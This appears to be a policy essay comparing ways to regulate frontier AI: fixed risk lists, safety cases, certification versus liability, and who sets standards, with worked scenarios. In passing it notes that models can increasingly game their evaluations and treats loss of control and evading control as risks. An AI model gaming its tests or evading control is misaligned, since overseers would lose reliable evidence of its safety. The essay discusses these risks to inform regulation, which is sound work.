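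A long list will mean less testing for each property unless somebody pays for more evidence. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing audits that cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and emergent social effects, with auditors stating how much confidence their findings deserve. For now they recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier developers in general and the next level up for the leaders. A regulator could apply the same idea to individual properties, requiring strong evidence on biological weapons and accepting weaker evidence on manipulation if the difference is disclosed. Customers could then see which findings are weaker, though they might ignore this.

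The risk of omitting harms that nobody has thought of is a poor argument for a longer list, because a longer list would omit them too. More tests might expose an unexpected danger by accident, especially if testers watch the model do varied work for a long time. Apart from that, the risk is a reason to make it quick to add items, or to have no fixed list.

### No fixed list

Supporters of safety cases, the structured arguments already used in the nuclear industry, reason as follows:

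1. Nobody can write down in advance every way a new model could cause harm.
2. A developer that only has to satisfy a list has little reason to look beyond it.
3. The developer should carry the burden of proof, because it built the model and wants to release it.

The developer should therefore argue that the model's total risk is acceptable in a stated setting, and an outside body should judge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the history behind the second premise. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics questioned rules-based regulation because it didn't encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. One was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Britain later required offshore platform operators to submit safety cases.

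The main advantage of a short list is flexibility. A developer can focus on the dangers that matter for its model and use evidence that no rule-maker anticipated. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would accept operational evidence, such as a company's security practices and its ability to respond to emergencies, alongside technical tests. It would also have the regulator, rather than the developer, set the acceptable level for certain risks.

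Suppose the regulator allows a total risk of catastrophe of 10 in 10,000 a year. A developer estimates the risk at 5 in 10,000 for biological weapons, 2 for cyberattacks, 1 for loss of control and 1 for everything else. The total is 9, so the model passes. If the true figure for loss of control is ten times higher, the total is 18, nearly twice the limit. The figure for "everything else" is a guess, because it covers harms that nobody named and no test supports it.

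Assessors, and the developers who choose the estimates, therefore have a great deal of discretion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges that some doubt normally remains even in a safety case with good evidence. It applies an established method, Assurance 2.0, to decide how much confidence a case deserves. Two assessors can still disagree after using this method, though it can make them explain why. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for building safety cases are at an early stage and that there is still little guidance on how to use the results of risk analyses in a case.

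Companies' existing documents give little reason to expect that they would argue carefully. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 0% for evidence that its safeguards would be sufficient, because they found no mention of providing such evidence, and 25% for stating the assumptions on which its safeguards depend. Meta wrote that framework without a regulator demanding a full case, so it might do better if a release depended on one.

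*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports putting the burden on developers but warns that governments will need the capacity to check their claims. Without that capacity, the company's experts will usually know more than the assessor. The company may also look for a lenient assessor. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. This would help more when the burden is on developers than under a fixed list, where a lenient assessor can be caught ignoring a specific requirement.

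A regulator can also limit discretion by listing dangers that every case has to address and leaving the list open. A developer would then fail if it said nothing about biological weapons, which are on the list, and would still have to look for dangers that aren't on it. The EU Code uses an open list like this, although it lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### No mandatory certification

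Opponents of mandatory certification have three main premises, and some of them accept only one or two:

1. Approval before release slows useful technology and gives officials a veto over it.
2. Nobody knows how to test for most severe risks yet, so rules written now will lock in poor methods.
3. A certificate based on poor tests makes people trust a model more than they should.

They conclude that governments should rely on disclosure, liability and voluntary standards, at least until testing improves.

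The analyst Dean Ball called the Hawley-Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Reason adds that time spent making models safer before release could instead go to keeping America's lead. The Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, similarly fears that Cantwell's framework could become an "FDA for AI" that threatens speech and innovation. Cato likes the role for NIST, whose standards are usually voluntary. But Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*, describes Cantwell's standards as enforceable, so Cato is praising a version of the plan that she probably doesn't intend.

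Delay is a real drawback of certification, but the objection to a veto is much weaker now that the government has already stopped Anthropic's models, in June, without a certification law or published standard. A company that wants to know in advance what would get its model blocked is worse off under this arrangement than under a clear rule. Opponents of certification could consistently object to both, but they would then have to support removing powers that the administration has already used.

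As an alternative, Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that large developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce severe risks, and that courts deal with actual harm under existing liability law. States would hold off on certain kinds of AI law for three years. Anthropic had a similar preference in 2024, when it suggested amendments to a Californian safety bill. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, it favoured "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" because catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practices were still developing. Two years later the company was circulating a bill that would let a court block a model before it did any harm.

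Liability is a weak deterrent when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth. Requiring insurance would narrow the gap, but an insurer would want evidence that the model was safe and would have to choose which tests to ask for.

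The point about premature rules is stronger. Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that lawmakers should keep test methods out of statutes and let an agency revise them. But that doesn't justify exempting developers from all requirements in the meantime, because they are already releasing models.

The premise about false assurance is the most interesting of the three because supporters of certification also accept it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that current methods can't measure what a credible certificate would need to show, partly because models can increasingly game their evaluations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how people treat results from a narrow test as evidence of broader safety, and how a benchmark score can become the de facto justification for deployment.

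A certificate can increase total harm. Suppose 100 hospitals use an uncertified model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in a year, for an average of one error a year. Certification halves the error rate, but another 200 hospitals start using the model because it is certified, so the average rises to 1.5 errors. Total harm falls only if certification reduces the error rate by a larger factor than it increases use. The new hospitals may still be better off overall, because they also get the model's benefits.

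The risk of false assurance is mainly an argument against certificates that report only a pass, especially on a long list of lightly tested properties. It is a weaker argument for having no certificates, because developers already publish reassuring test results and customers already rely on them. An honest certificate that states its date, setting and level of confidence might make people more cautious than a company's own announcement does. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends adding structured safety cases, realistic tests with tools, incident histories and statements of the remaining risk.

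### Who sets the standard?

A short list of required properties with a demanding standard can stop more models than a long list that developers interpret for themselves.

| | Developer decides what is acceptable | Government decides |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14409, for developers that opt in |
| Longer list | EU Code of Practice | Cantwell's framework, if its standards are binding |

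Anthropic's draft is closest to the top left because Commerce could never set a safety standard under it, although a judge could stop a model in an emergency.

On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask that "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they also asked for independent evaluation of models before internal or external use, and for states to remain free to go further.

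The letter doesn't specify how many properties the standards should cover. It says further rules on child safety and chatbots deserve attention, but leaves them out of its minimum. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies both campaign on children's safety, yet they signed the letter. They could accept a short list to start with, but not one that companies write for themselves. Similarly, Hashim and colleagues cited government testing and standards, not the number of risks, when they called the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three bills in Congress.

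CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* supports the signatories with evidence from other safety-critical industries, where government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the definition. Those agencies have had decades to learn, while an AI regulator would start with far less expertise. An AI regulator could also treat companies unfairly. Anthropic's June framework includes an option that would let an agency act only on specified violations, such as an outside evaluation finding a significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment. This limits political abuse but moves the decision to the evaluator, which is dangerous if the developer can choose the evaluator.

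### A model that is only good at cyberattacks

Suppose a new model is better than any rival at finding and exploiting software flaws, mediocre at biology, and shows no sign of evading control. A short list works well here, because quick tests can clear the model on biological weapons and evaluators can spend most of their time on cyberattacks. Blocking the model would be harder. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that damage above $1 billion was imminent, and a developer that sold the model only to vetted defenders would have a good argument that it was not.

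Cantwell's list would also cover the danger, and NIST could set a lower standard. But if child safety were a condition of release, the developer of a tool for security firms might have to run child-safety tests for no good reason. A safety case avoids this because it applies to a stated setting. The developer could argue for restricted access, and the assessor could reject the argument if customers were likely to resell that access. The assessor would need serious cyber expertise to judge this.

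Without mandatory certification, the government would depend on the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, which cover cyber ability. Those reviews work as long as developers take part. Liability adds little, since the victim of a hack can rarely prove which model the attacker used. According to LawAI, Trahan said that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities motivated her to support a federal bill.

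### A danger that appears after the list is written

Suppose that, a year after a law takes effect, doctors discover that long conversations with popular models lead some patients to stop taking their medication. Several hundred people a year could die as a result. Anthropic's draft lets Commerce ask a judge to act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover these deaths. Anthropic said in June that the set of risks might need to change, but Hashim reports that the draft gives Commerce no way to set new standards.

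The FRONTIER Act would do only slightly better. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce with narrow rulemaking powers, including setting minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. But Congress would define catastrophic risk in the statute itself, so the Under Secretary probably couldn't add a danger of this kind. The deaths wouldn't come from a single incident either.

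Cantwell's framework would have NIST update its standards regularly, but only for catastrophic harm, which might not include hundreds of separate deaths. Its liability rule looks more useful, because developers would be liable for foreseeable harm, and the harm would be foreseeable as soon as the doctors published.

The safety case would allow the fastest response. The developer had claimed that total risk was acceptable, and because the new finding undermines that claim, the assessor could withdraw approval without waiting for Congress. This only works if the developer has to keep the case up to date, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends, and if somebody is looking for such findings. A developer whose approval depends on the safety case has a reason not to fund research that would undermine it.

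Ball's reliance on the courts is also more plausible here than for cyberattacks, because the victims and the model are known. Families have already sued over the suicides of teenagers who had formed close relationships with chatbots. The lawsuits come after the deaths but could change how companies treat later users.

If the newly discovered danger could kill thousands of people at once, lawsuits would come too late. A short list could still work if the law let the agency add a danger temporarily, say for 180 days, and require tests for it while Congress decided whether to keep it. The agency would have to publish its evidence, and the item would lapse if Congress did nothing. This would give officials some of the discretion Anthropic wants to avoid, but only temporarily.
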